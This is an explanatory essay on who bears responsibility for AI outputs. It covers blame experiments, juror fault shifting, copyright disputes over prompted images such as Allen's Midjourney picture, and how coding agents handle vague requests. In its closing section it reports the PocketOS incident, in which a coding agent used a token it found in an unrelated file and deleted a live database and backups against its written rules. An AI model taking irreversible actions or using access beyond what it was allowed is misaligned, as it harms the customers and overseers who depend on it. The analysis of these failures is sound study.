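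Jones needed Smith's cooperation to get Clifford shot, and Smith could have refused. Many of the human helpers did refuse, even when the dishonesty involved only a few cents. If an AI agent complies more readily than a human would, the user's request has more influence on the outcome, which is a reason to hold the user more responsible for a dishonest request, regardless of who or what fills in the details.

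### From opinion to verdict

Experiments like these show how people judge and which changes in a story affect their judgement, but they can't show who is actually responsible. Brown made the same request whether the story described the AI as one system or as two parts, so the description can't have halved his responsibility.

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible even when the AI chose the crime. But the gap is about whether anyone deserves the blame, and Danaher worried that people would look for someone to punish even when nobody deserved it. Epstein and colleagues more cautiously present their own findings as evidence of what participants think, not of who should be accountable.

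Public opinion can still affect what happens to people, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. In the United States, jurors may also have to divide the fault among the parties. They can't assign any to an AI system, since it isn't a legal person.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors might reassign the blame they would otherwise have put on an AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States, taught them some basic legal tests of fault and gave each person two of four stories. In one, an AI system deletes business data. In another, an editor gives an unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer. Then they learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

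About 36 per cent of the participants included in this analysis gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One participant blamed it for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Another thought the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it, but still gave it 35 per cent of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues, unlike Joo, found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and attributing a mind to AI. However, they asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the stories.

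In 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. One might have expected the share to pass to the deployer instead, as an employer can be liable for what an employee does. One participant reasoned this way, writing that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's share if their proportions stay the same. Suppose a participant assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the author of the leaked manuscript, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, in the same proportions, the author would get about 12 per cent, the deployer 47 and the editor 41. In 27 per cent of the cases, the victim or the user received more of the fault than this rescaling would explain.

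One participant who started with those figures changed them to 25 per cent for the author, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the editor. The deployer's share went down, although the deployer had put the AI to work. Under a common American rule, a victim's compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault. If the leak had cost the author $100,000, this change would have reduced her compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

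## A picture made from a prompt: who makes the unspecified details

In the United States, jurors can't assign fault to an AI system, and copyright law doesn't recognize a machine as an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the copyright rule with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He told the US Copyright Office that a program he called the Creativity Machine had made it on its own, and he named the program as the author.

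The Office refused to register the picture, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. As Dunning, Lee and colleagues explain in *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection* (2025), the court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only for people. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or widower. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Jordan Mills reported in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026).

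Thaler had said that he played no part in making the picture. Most people who make pictures with AI do play a part by describing what they want, but they leave the other details open. The courts have not yet settled whether describing the picture can make them the author of those details.

### Allen's 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair. It shows figures in long gowns on a vast stage, facing a bright round opening.

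Midjourney starts from random visual noise, like the static on an old television, and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the user's text prompt. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief filed on 16 January, Allen reported entering prompts "at least 624 times". Each time he got four candidate pictures, for a total of at least 2,496. He picked one, had Midjourney generate variations on it and accepted one of those. Then he fixed some details in Photoshop and used other software to increase the resolution.

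Allen refused to show the Office his prompts, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick. He said they covered things such as subject, tone, use of colour, composition and era. He did not claim to have specified how many people there were, what their dresses looked like or where the light came from.

Allen's application to the Copyright Office named him as the only author and didn't mention AI, but the Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney. The examiner thought Allen's own edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed, in a brief statement, the parts Midjourney had generated. Allen declined because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office refused to register it, and turned him down again on two requests for reconsideration. The dispute is therefore about the picture as it was before he edited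 it in Photoshop.

Allen sued in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked the court to rule for him without a trial and compared Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Office's January brief asked the court to rule for the Office instead. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when the law firm Faegre Drinker discussed it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only order it to reconsider his application, not to register the picture.

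### Telling an artist what to paint

The U.S. Copyright Office had explained its general position a year earlier in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over a system's output to make them its authors, at least with the technology available at the time. Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how the picture expresses them.

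The Office compared this to commissioning an artist. In one case, a charity thought of a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The artist was an author because he had designed and made the sculpture. The charity's detailed suggestions did not make it an author as well. But a person who gives instructions can be the author if following them is purely mechanical. In another case, a man had a printer combine a set of maps. A court accepted that he could be the author, because he had directed the work in detail and the printer hadn't changed anything of substance.

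To show how much a prompt leaves open, the US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the glasses and the pipe. But the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mentioned the human hand that held the newspaper in the picture. When the Office entered the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

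According to the U.S. Copyright Office, prompting many times doesn't strengthen a claim to copyright, because each new prompt only produces another chance result and American copyright doesn't reward effort. In Allen's case, the Office added that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true, but Allen saw each result and could change his wording. Someone who has learned from hundreds of failures probably has more control than a beginner. Allen kept his prompts secret, so it is hard to say how much more control he had.

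The law firm Perkins Coie criticised another part of the comparison. The Office's report says that a client can oversee and direct a human artist, but it doesn't clearly explain why an AI user can't do the same. This is a fair complaint, but it may not help Allen much, because a client doesn't become an author just by overseeing a sculptor, and the same would apply to a user overseeing Midjourney.

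Users can still claim a good deal, and the Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI. Its report describes several ways to qualify:

| What the person does | Example | What copyright can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges generated pictures | *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from Midjourney | The text, and the selection and arrangement of text and images, but not the images themselves |
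| Supplies a drawing | *Rose Enigma*, a hand-drawn mask with roses that an AI system made to look realistic | Whatever is still visible of the drawing |
| Edits the result | Replacing part of a generated landscape | The changes, if they are creative enough |
| Uses generated material in a larger work | A film with AI special effects | The film as a whole, but not the effects on their own |

### Why the photographer was an author

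Allen's best comparison is with photography. A company copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, selected the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

But the camera also recorded countless details Sarony had not chosen, such as the position of each hair on Wilde's head, so the number of details left open can't distinguish him from Allen. The number of rejected pictures doesn't distinguish them either. Picking one picture out of 2,496 settles about as much as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. A photographer who picks one frame from a roll of 36 settles even less by that choice, and may still be the author.

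Whether a user can predict a picture doesn't settle who made its details, and the Copyright Office rejects predictability as a test. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where his paint would land, and a photographer who leaves a camera in a forest doesn't know which animal will walk past, yet both can be authors. Midjourney lets users fix the "seed", a number that determines the starting noise, and the same prompt then gives a nearly identical picture each time. A user who has run a prompt for a cat once can then predict the result without having decided what the cat looks like.

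The Office judges authorship by the degree of human control. This is a better test, but less clear than it sounds. The cat prompt asked for a "medium shot", a centred composition and "bright soft diffused light", much like the choices that made Sarony an author. But those words fit innumerable pictures, whereas Sarony arranged one particular scene. If he didn't like a shadow, he could move a curtain and leave Wilde's pose and costume as they were. According to the Office, when Allen disliked something, he could only reject the entire picture and try again.

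This suggests a more precise test, which is whether the person could have changed one detail and kept the rest. Sarony could have changed the pose, the costume or the light. The photographer in the forest could not have changed the animal but could have changed the angle or the exposure, and the Office bases copyright in such pictures mainly on choices of that kind. Someone who selects the path in a generated meadow and replaces it with a stream changes that detail and keeps the rest. The test would explain why the Office thinks editing tools can give users a kind of control that prompts alone do not.

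Image generators released since early 2025 let people make such changes in plain English, and the Office says in its brief that Allen's case is not about them. A ruling against Allen would therefore leave much of what people now do with these systems undecided.

A photographer doesn't get copyright in everything the camera records. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, the photograph showed a girl riding piggyback on her father in front of a church. The court found that the copyright didn't cover the pose, their clothes or the church. The Copyright Office wanted to treat Allen's picture in much the same way, by separating what he had contributed from what he hadn't. Even if the court in Allen's case accepts the comparison with cameras, it may not give him copyright in the whole picture.

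Allen also cited an article claiming that Sarony's assistants staged the scene and operated the camera. The Office replied that this is irrelevant because the Supreme Court didn't consider it. That is a good answer about what the Court decided, but if the article is right, Sarony may have been more like a client commissioning a picture than the Court realised.

### The Chinese ruling

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached a different conclusion in *Li v. Liu*. Li had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for infringing his rights in it. The court agreed that an author must be human, but held that Li was the author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court found that Li's selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed that the picture resulted from his "intellectual achievements" and expressed something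 personal. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

Allen reported over four times as many prompts as Li. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but it seems unlikely that Li won because he worked harder. The Beijing court treated prompts and adjustments as creative choices that show in the picture, whereas the Office treats prompts as requests that something else carries out. Japan's 2024 guidelines are closer to the Beijing court's view because they take into account how many attempts the user made and how the user selected from the results. A British law of 1988 covers computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author, even though that person may not have decided any of the details.

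These laws differ partly because they reward different things, so we can't determine who made the details from any one of them alone. If the Office's view prevails in the United States, the details that Midjourney added to Allen's picture have no author, and anyone may copy them. This is a little like a responsibility gap, except that nobody has to have been harmed.

Who made the unspecified details can matter a great deal to someone who wants to sell the picture. Brumfiel's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) describes a legal fight over who, if anyone, owns Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick. Its creator used only seven prompts to make it.

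### Robot-painters and toasters

If neither the user nor the law's idea of an author accounts for the details, one could credit the machine. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has written that the algorithm, not the human, is the "artistic" agent. Holtgrave argues in *An Agent or a Tool?* that we say such things only because we don't know how to use the machine properly.

Holtgrave accepts that we could call AI an agent in some weak sense, but he asks why we should if a human's agency can already explain the result. If he tries to dry his hair with a toaster and his hair burns, he says, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation.

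Holtgrave's main example is a painter who buys a robot. It draws a single line just as she wants, but when she asks for something complicated, the result often surprises her. Over time she learns how to word her commands and what to expect from them. A bystander who sees the robot at work says that the robot made the painting. The painter considers the robot a device like any other, and Holtgrave thinks the bystander would have to agree if he knew what she knows. She doesn't need to understand how the robot works inside, just as a photographer doesn't need to know the physics of a camera.

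The user also does not need complete control over the picture to be the agent who makes it. Someone who throws dice to get a random number is the only agent involved, even though chance determines the number. Holtgrave is right that a surprising result is not evidence of a second agent.

Knowing how to get the right result from something doesn't make it a tool. An editor who has worked with the same illustrator for twenty years may know exactly which instructions will produce which drawing, but the illustrator still draws it. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers but would still miss something by not seeing him as an agent. Ignorance may explain why people talk about toasters as if they had wishes, but it doesn't follow that every description of a machine as an agent comes from ignorance.

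Holtgrave's argument also doesn't make Allen the author of the gowns. Someone who rolls a six produces it without choosing it. Likewise, Allen could be the only agent who made the picture and still not have decided most of what is in it. Holtgrave himself says that a one-line prompt contributes about as much to a finished song as a single brushstroke does to a painting.

### Less credit, but the same blame

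Holtgrave thinks credit and blame go together. If the robot's painting has an inconsistency, the painter made a mistake in using the robot. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Nyholm and Danaher, argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that they don't always. People who use AI to produce something good may deserve less credit than if they had made it themselves, because it took less skill and effort. But they can still deserve blame if they use it to cause harm or carelessly pass on something harmful.

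Suppose a woman types one line into an image generator and gets a beautiful poster for a charity run, but the map in the corner shows a route that leads onto a motorway. Most people would blame her for the map but would not call her a talented artist. This may look unfair, because she drew no part of the poster.

The two judgements are consistent because they are about different acts. She gets no credit for drawing the poster because she didn't draw it, but she is to blame for putting it up without checking the map. Both judgements would still hold if a human designer had drawn the poster. Similarly, the owner of Köhler's guard dog can be to blame for a bite that was not her own.

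She can also earn credit for her own part. If she had compared fifty posters and picked the best, she would deserve some praise for her taste, and if she had noticed the mistake in the map, some for her care. So the asymmetry between credit and blame comes largely from the difference between making a picture and releasing it. It becomes unfair if people deny her credit because the system settled the details, but blame her as if she had chosen to send runners onto a motorway, because she was careless, which is less bad than wanting them to get hurt.

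A user is also inconsistent if she says that she made the lovely light in a picture but the AI made the six-fingered hand, when she had the same control over both and could easily have seen the hand.

Other faults are much harder to see. The poster might closely resemble a painting by someone she has never heard of, and a reasonable search might not find the painting. She would then deserve neither credit for the design nor blame for the resemblance, even if the painter had a good reason to ask her to take the poster down.

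## An ambiguous coding task: ask, assume or stop

Someone who dislikes a generated picture can discard it and try again, but a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) may fill in a missing detail by deleting something.

Suppose a programmer at a company that sells concert tickets tells a coding agent to "clean up the old user records". The database holds records for 50,000 customers. About 12,000 of them haven't logged in for a year, 4,000 haven't logged in for three years, and 900 have closed their accounts. Any of these groups could be the "old" ones. "Clean up" could also mean deleting the records, archiving them (moving them to separate storage, where the agent can still retrieve them), or just merging duplicates and fixing misspelt addresses.

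*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) mentions hedging as one common way for chatbots to respond to requests that leave something out. A database command can't hedge, because it changes particular records in a particular way. The agent has three options:

| Option | What the agent does | What it costs the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks which records she means and what to do with them | A few minutes, or a whole evening if she has gone home and expected to find the job done |
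| Assume | Picks a meaning, carries it out and reports what it did | Nothing if the guess is right; otherwise the work of undoing it, if she can |
| Stop | Changes nothing, and perhaps leaves her a list of inactive accounts | She has to do the rest herself or write a better request |

Whether to ask or assume depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad a wrong one would be. If p is the probability that the guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of a question, asking is cheaper when

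(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent's guess is 90 per cent likely to be right, and answering a question takes her five minutes. If restoring wrongly deleted records from a backup takes 20 hours, she loses two hours on average when the agent deletes without asking. If moving wrongly archived records back takes 20 minutes, she loses two minutes on average when it archives without asking. With these invented figures, the agent should archive without asking, but it shouldn't delete without asking unless it is about 99.6 per cent sure. The loss can be much larger than 20 hours of work, as when a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS.

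Archiving is sometimes unsafe, though. If the 900 people who closed their accounts had asked the company to erase their data, the archive would keep data the company had to delete, and months might pass before anyone noticed.

### Where the guess comes from

If the agent takes "old" to mean a year without a login, that figure could have come from several places:

| Source | What might be there | Who is behind it |
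|---|---|---|
| Training | Many examples of code that uses a year as the cut-off | The developer, and the people who wrote the examples |
| The deployer's standing instructions | A rule that accounts count as inactive after a year | The company that put the agent to work |
| Files in view | A setting that reads "inactive after 365 days" | A colleague who may have left |
| Earlier conversation | A remark that customers who skip a year have lapsed | The programmer herself |

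The people in the last column did different things. The colleague may have chosen 365 days to decide who should get a reminder email, in which case he never decided that any account should be deleted. The programmer may have made her remark while planning a discount. If the figure came from training, perhaps nobody chose it for any purpose, and the developer only decided to let the model fill such gaps.

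Developers do choose some defaults deliberately. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" at what to do when neither the user nor the developer of an application has stated a preference. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also distinguishes information from instructions. By default, text that the model finds in a file or gets back from a program has no authority over it. The colleague's setting can therefore be evidence of what the programmer wants, but the agent shouldn't obey a comment in the same file that tells it to delete everything.

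OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes a subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This makes it more likely that the model will use something the user said for one purpose to decide a step in another task.

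### How good the guesses are

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. At least one human annotator had judged each requirement important. A typical prompt stated ten of the requirements for a task and left out the other ten, and automated checks measured how often the model's answers met each one.

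In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model guessed the unstated requirement, meaning that at least 98 per cent of its answers met it. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Cleaning up a customer database involves many such requirements. For example, the company might want to keep the record of any inactive customer who is still owed a refund.

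The guesses also changed when the models were updated. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce it than the May version. Across updates to two families of models, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

Stronger models guessed better in this study, so current ones probably guess better still. But updates can change what a model does by default. The programmer's agent might archive old records in March and delete them in April, even though her request and the deployer's instructions were the same. The developer's update would have caused that change, even if nobody at the developer had thought about customer records.

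Putting every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem. As Yang and colleagues added more requirements, the models' success in following them fell by up to 19 per cent. Software that took account of which requirements the model was failing to meet improved results by an average of 4.8 per cent over other methods.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can ask instead of guessing, but only if it notices that information is missing. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model rewrote each problem report to leave out most of the detail. Coding agents then tried to fix the problems with the full report, with only the short one, or with the short one and the option of questioning a simulated user who knew everything in the full report.

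In this experiment, the agents that could ask questions were required to, because they almost never did otherwise. Asking improved their success rate by up to 74 per cent compared with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, did 89 per cent as well with questions as with the full report. For Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, the figure was only 54 per cent.

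Another experiment made questions optional. Each agent received either a full or a short report, and the researchers varied how strongly they encouraged it to ask. The table shows how often four of the models failed to ask about a short report, and how often they asked needlessly about a full one:

| Model | Told it could ask: failed to ask / asked needlessly | Told that asking was critical: failed to ask / asked needlessly |
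|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 10% / 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 6% / 93% |

Qwen never asked questions, while Llama, when strongly encouraged, asked about nearly everything. Neither did much better than chance at deciding whether a report was incomplete. Stronger encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more often about both complete and incomplete reports, and only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. So telling an agent to ask when it is unsure may change how often it asks without making it much better at recognising when it needs to.

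These models are old, so we can't infer from the percentages how often current ones miss a gap. The task may also have been easier than real work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed more detail than real users usually leave out, which should have made the gaps obvious, and they note that their simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one.

The quality of the questions also mattered. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked about six questions per problem, some about details it could have looked up, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user didn't know. An agent cleaning up the ticket company's records could check for itself whether the database stores login dates, but it would have to ask the programmer whether she still needs the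 old customers for her tax return.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) takes this further by measuring how much different kinds of information help an agent complete a software task, then using the results to train models to ask better questions. This is sensible if completing the task is all that matters, but a program that deletes inactive customers and one that archives them might pass the same tests. Training a model only to pass those tests would do little to teach it to ask which program the user wanted.

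### Who stops whom

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the figure rose to over 40 per cent by around 750 sessions.

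Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That works when the mistake is a badly written function, but the user may be too late to stop a deletion.

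On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% |
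| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed what they wanted | 5% |

Claude Code stopped to offer a choice of approaches nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request. This suggests that users more often left open how to do a task than what they wanted done, though a request like "clean up the old user records" leaves both open.

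Anthropic acknowledges that these figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. They also can't show how often it made a wrong assumption that nobody noticed. Someone who approves everything automatically and finds a tidy database in the morning may have no reason to check for missing customer records.

Most wrong guesses are probably easy to repair. In a separate sample of nearly a million software calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls.

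### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives an example much like the programmer's request: a model might misunderstand "clean up my desktop" and delete all the user's files. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should try to minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause.

In another example, a user tells the model to delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the response OpenAI recommends, the model offers to archive them instead and waits for an answer. The user had clearly specified that step, but OpenAI wanted the model to check because the deletion might be hard to undo.

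The 2025 rules also required the user and the model to share a clear understanding of what the model may do on its own. This "scope of autonomy" covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must pause. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks the user to confirm them. It asks once for the whole trip, because people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything without reading it.

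The model must keep to this scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If the agent at the ticket company notices that the payment records are also a mess, it should tell the programmer and not change the records.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2025 Model Spec with its October 2026 replacement and found them "philosophically and practically similar", but the new version puts more emphasis on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version also has a section on human oversight, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Models should make their mistakes and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.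 This is close to what Nyholm called supervised agency.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026). It says Claude should hold what it does on its own judgement to a higher standard than what someone has explicitly told it to do. Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Stricter about what nobody asked for

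By Anthropic's standard, deleting 12,000 records would be worse if Claude had chosen that interpretation of "clean up" than if the programmer had told it to delete everyone who hadn't logged in for a year. This holds even if Claude ran the same command and deleted the same data in both cases. Similarly, participants in the experiments about Henry Brown blamed the AI more when it chose to hack the bank than when Brown ordered it to.

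We judge people this way too. A gardener who cuts down a healthy tree has an excuse if the owner told him to, but not if the owner only said "tidy up the garden". The excuse depends on who made the decision, so applying the same standard to Claude may seem to treat it as an agent that makes its own decisions.

But it can also make sense to set stricter limits on what a product does automatically. A thermostat might let a resident set the room to 28 degrees by hand but never exceed 22 on its automatic schedule. The automatic limit is stricter because no person has considered the temperature before the heating comes on, not because the thermostat is responsible for its conduct. Likewise, if the programmer specifies the cut-off herself, someone who knows the business has at least thought about it.

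So the stricter standard alone doesn't show that Anthropic treats Claude as an agent. Better evidence is that, to follow it, Claude has to work out from ordinary language what the programmer asked for and what she merely failed to rule out, whereas a manufacturer can build the difference between the dial and the schedule into a thermostat. The line isn't always clear, because deleting records is one way of cleaning them up. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, whether the agent did what it was told depends on how its action is described. It was told to clean up the records, but not to delete 12,000 accounts.

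A system that can usually draw this distinction and choose a milder step when unsure has at least the modest kind of agency that Symons and Abumusab describe. In a footnote to its study of Claude Code, Anthropic similarly says that stopping to ask a question is, in a sense, a form of agency.

It doesn't follow that Claude is to blame if it deletes the records anyway. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and says its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The standard is therefore also part of how the company makes its product, much like a limit in a thermostat's design. If Claude often failed to meet it, Anthropic would have to improve the training or warn its customers.

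In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI called its assistant "fundamentally a tool" but also compared it to a "conscientious employee" who may politely push back. The two descriptions are compatible if "employee" describes how the model should behave and "tool" describes whom it serves. They conflict only if a tool can't exercise any judgement, since OpenAI plainly expects the model to do so in the rest of the document. The 2026 version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but the new name doesn't settle whether the model is an agent either.

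Rules for the model also don't limit what it can technically do. The ticket company could give its agent a database login that can archive records but can't delete them. A wrong guess about the old customers would then probably take the programmer 20 minutes to fix, whether or not the model had followed its developer's rules.

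## The PocketOS database deleted by a coding agent

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, had no such limit on its coding agent in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the result in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was part of Cursor, Anysphere's coding product, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software, when it found that some login details didn't match. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task. A token is a string of characters that programs use like a password. The agent used it to send a one-line request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live customer database, and the recent backups disappeared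 with it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms couldn't tell who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he called 23 April "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also give 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", perhaps confusing the deletion with Crane's post about it.

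At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) described all later data as permanently lost. But by Monday Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site.

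Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but they are counting from when they got in touch over the weekend, not from the deletion. Crane had written that he alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply, so it is unclear why the recovery didn't start sooner.

### Instructions and permissions

Three things bore on what the agent should or could do:

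| Layer | Who set it | What it covered | Did it allow the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | PocketOS | A routine task in staging | No, nobody had asked for a deletion |
| The written rules | Cursor and PocketOS | No guessing, and no destructive commands unless the user asked for them | No |
| The token | PocketOS created it; Railway determined what it could do | Everything in the Railway account | Yes |

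The agent received the request and the rules as text instructions, which it might or might not follow. The token gave it permission in the technical sense. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and carried out the deletion, as it would have for a person or an ordinary script.

The agent broke its rules, though this is less obvious. The rule about destructive commands mentions only git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it doesn't literally cover a request to a hosting company. But the rule was meant to prevent irreversible damage that nobody had asked for, and deleting a database is worse than overwriting some code. The other rule was never to guess. If the agent believed the volume held only test data, it guessed wrongly, and if it knew the volume held live data, it destroyed that data without being asked. Either way it acted against its instructions, and we can establish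 this without relying on its confession.

Crane had created the token just to add and remove web domains. He says Railway never warned him that the token could do anything else, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind of token to pick. Both may be partly right, because most of the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token limited to PocketOS's live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

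Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that the agent never exceeded the access "it had been handed". The token did permit what the agent did, but nobody had given the agent this token for this job. A cleaner who finds the key to a safe can open the safe, even if her employer never meant her to. Railway's software could not detect that Crane had meant the token only for domains.

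### Who deleted it

The agent alone chose to delete the database. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" in a passage labelled as AI-generated. Abdelwahab writes both that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and that it was a "next word predictor" doing what such machines do.

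These descriptions are compatible if choosing requires no more than it did for the mouse on the ice. The agent met an obstacle, settled on a way around it and found the means to carry it out, none of which Davidson's bat could do. It could also have avoided the mistake by asking Crane or reading in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But this modest kind of agency isn't enough to make the agent blameworthy.

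Crane's company chose the agent, wrote some of its rules and kept the token in a file the agent could read. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Developer's AI agent nukes live code and backups* attributes the incident partly to a decision to give an agent access to the live system. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent was working in staging and found the token itself. He says he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do.

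Crane could have foreseen that an agent might use a password it came across, though hardly this particular deletion. He could also have learned from the documentation that his backups were in the same volume as his data. A recent copy kept elsewhere would have spared his customers much of their trouble. He doesn't say whether the agent needed anyone's approval before running commands, so we can't tell whether someone at PocketOS had a chance to stop it. He blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and doesn't mention any failure by his own company.

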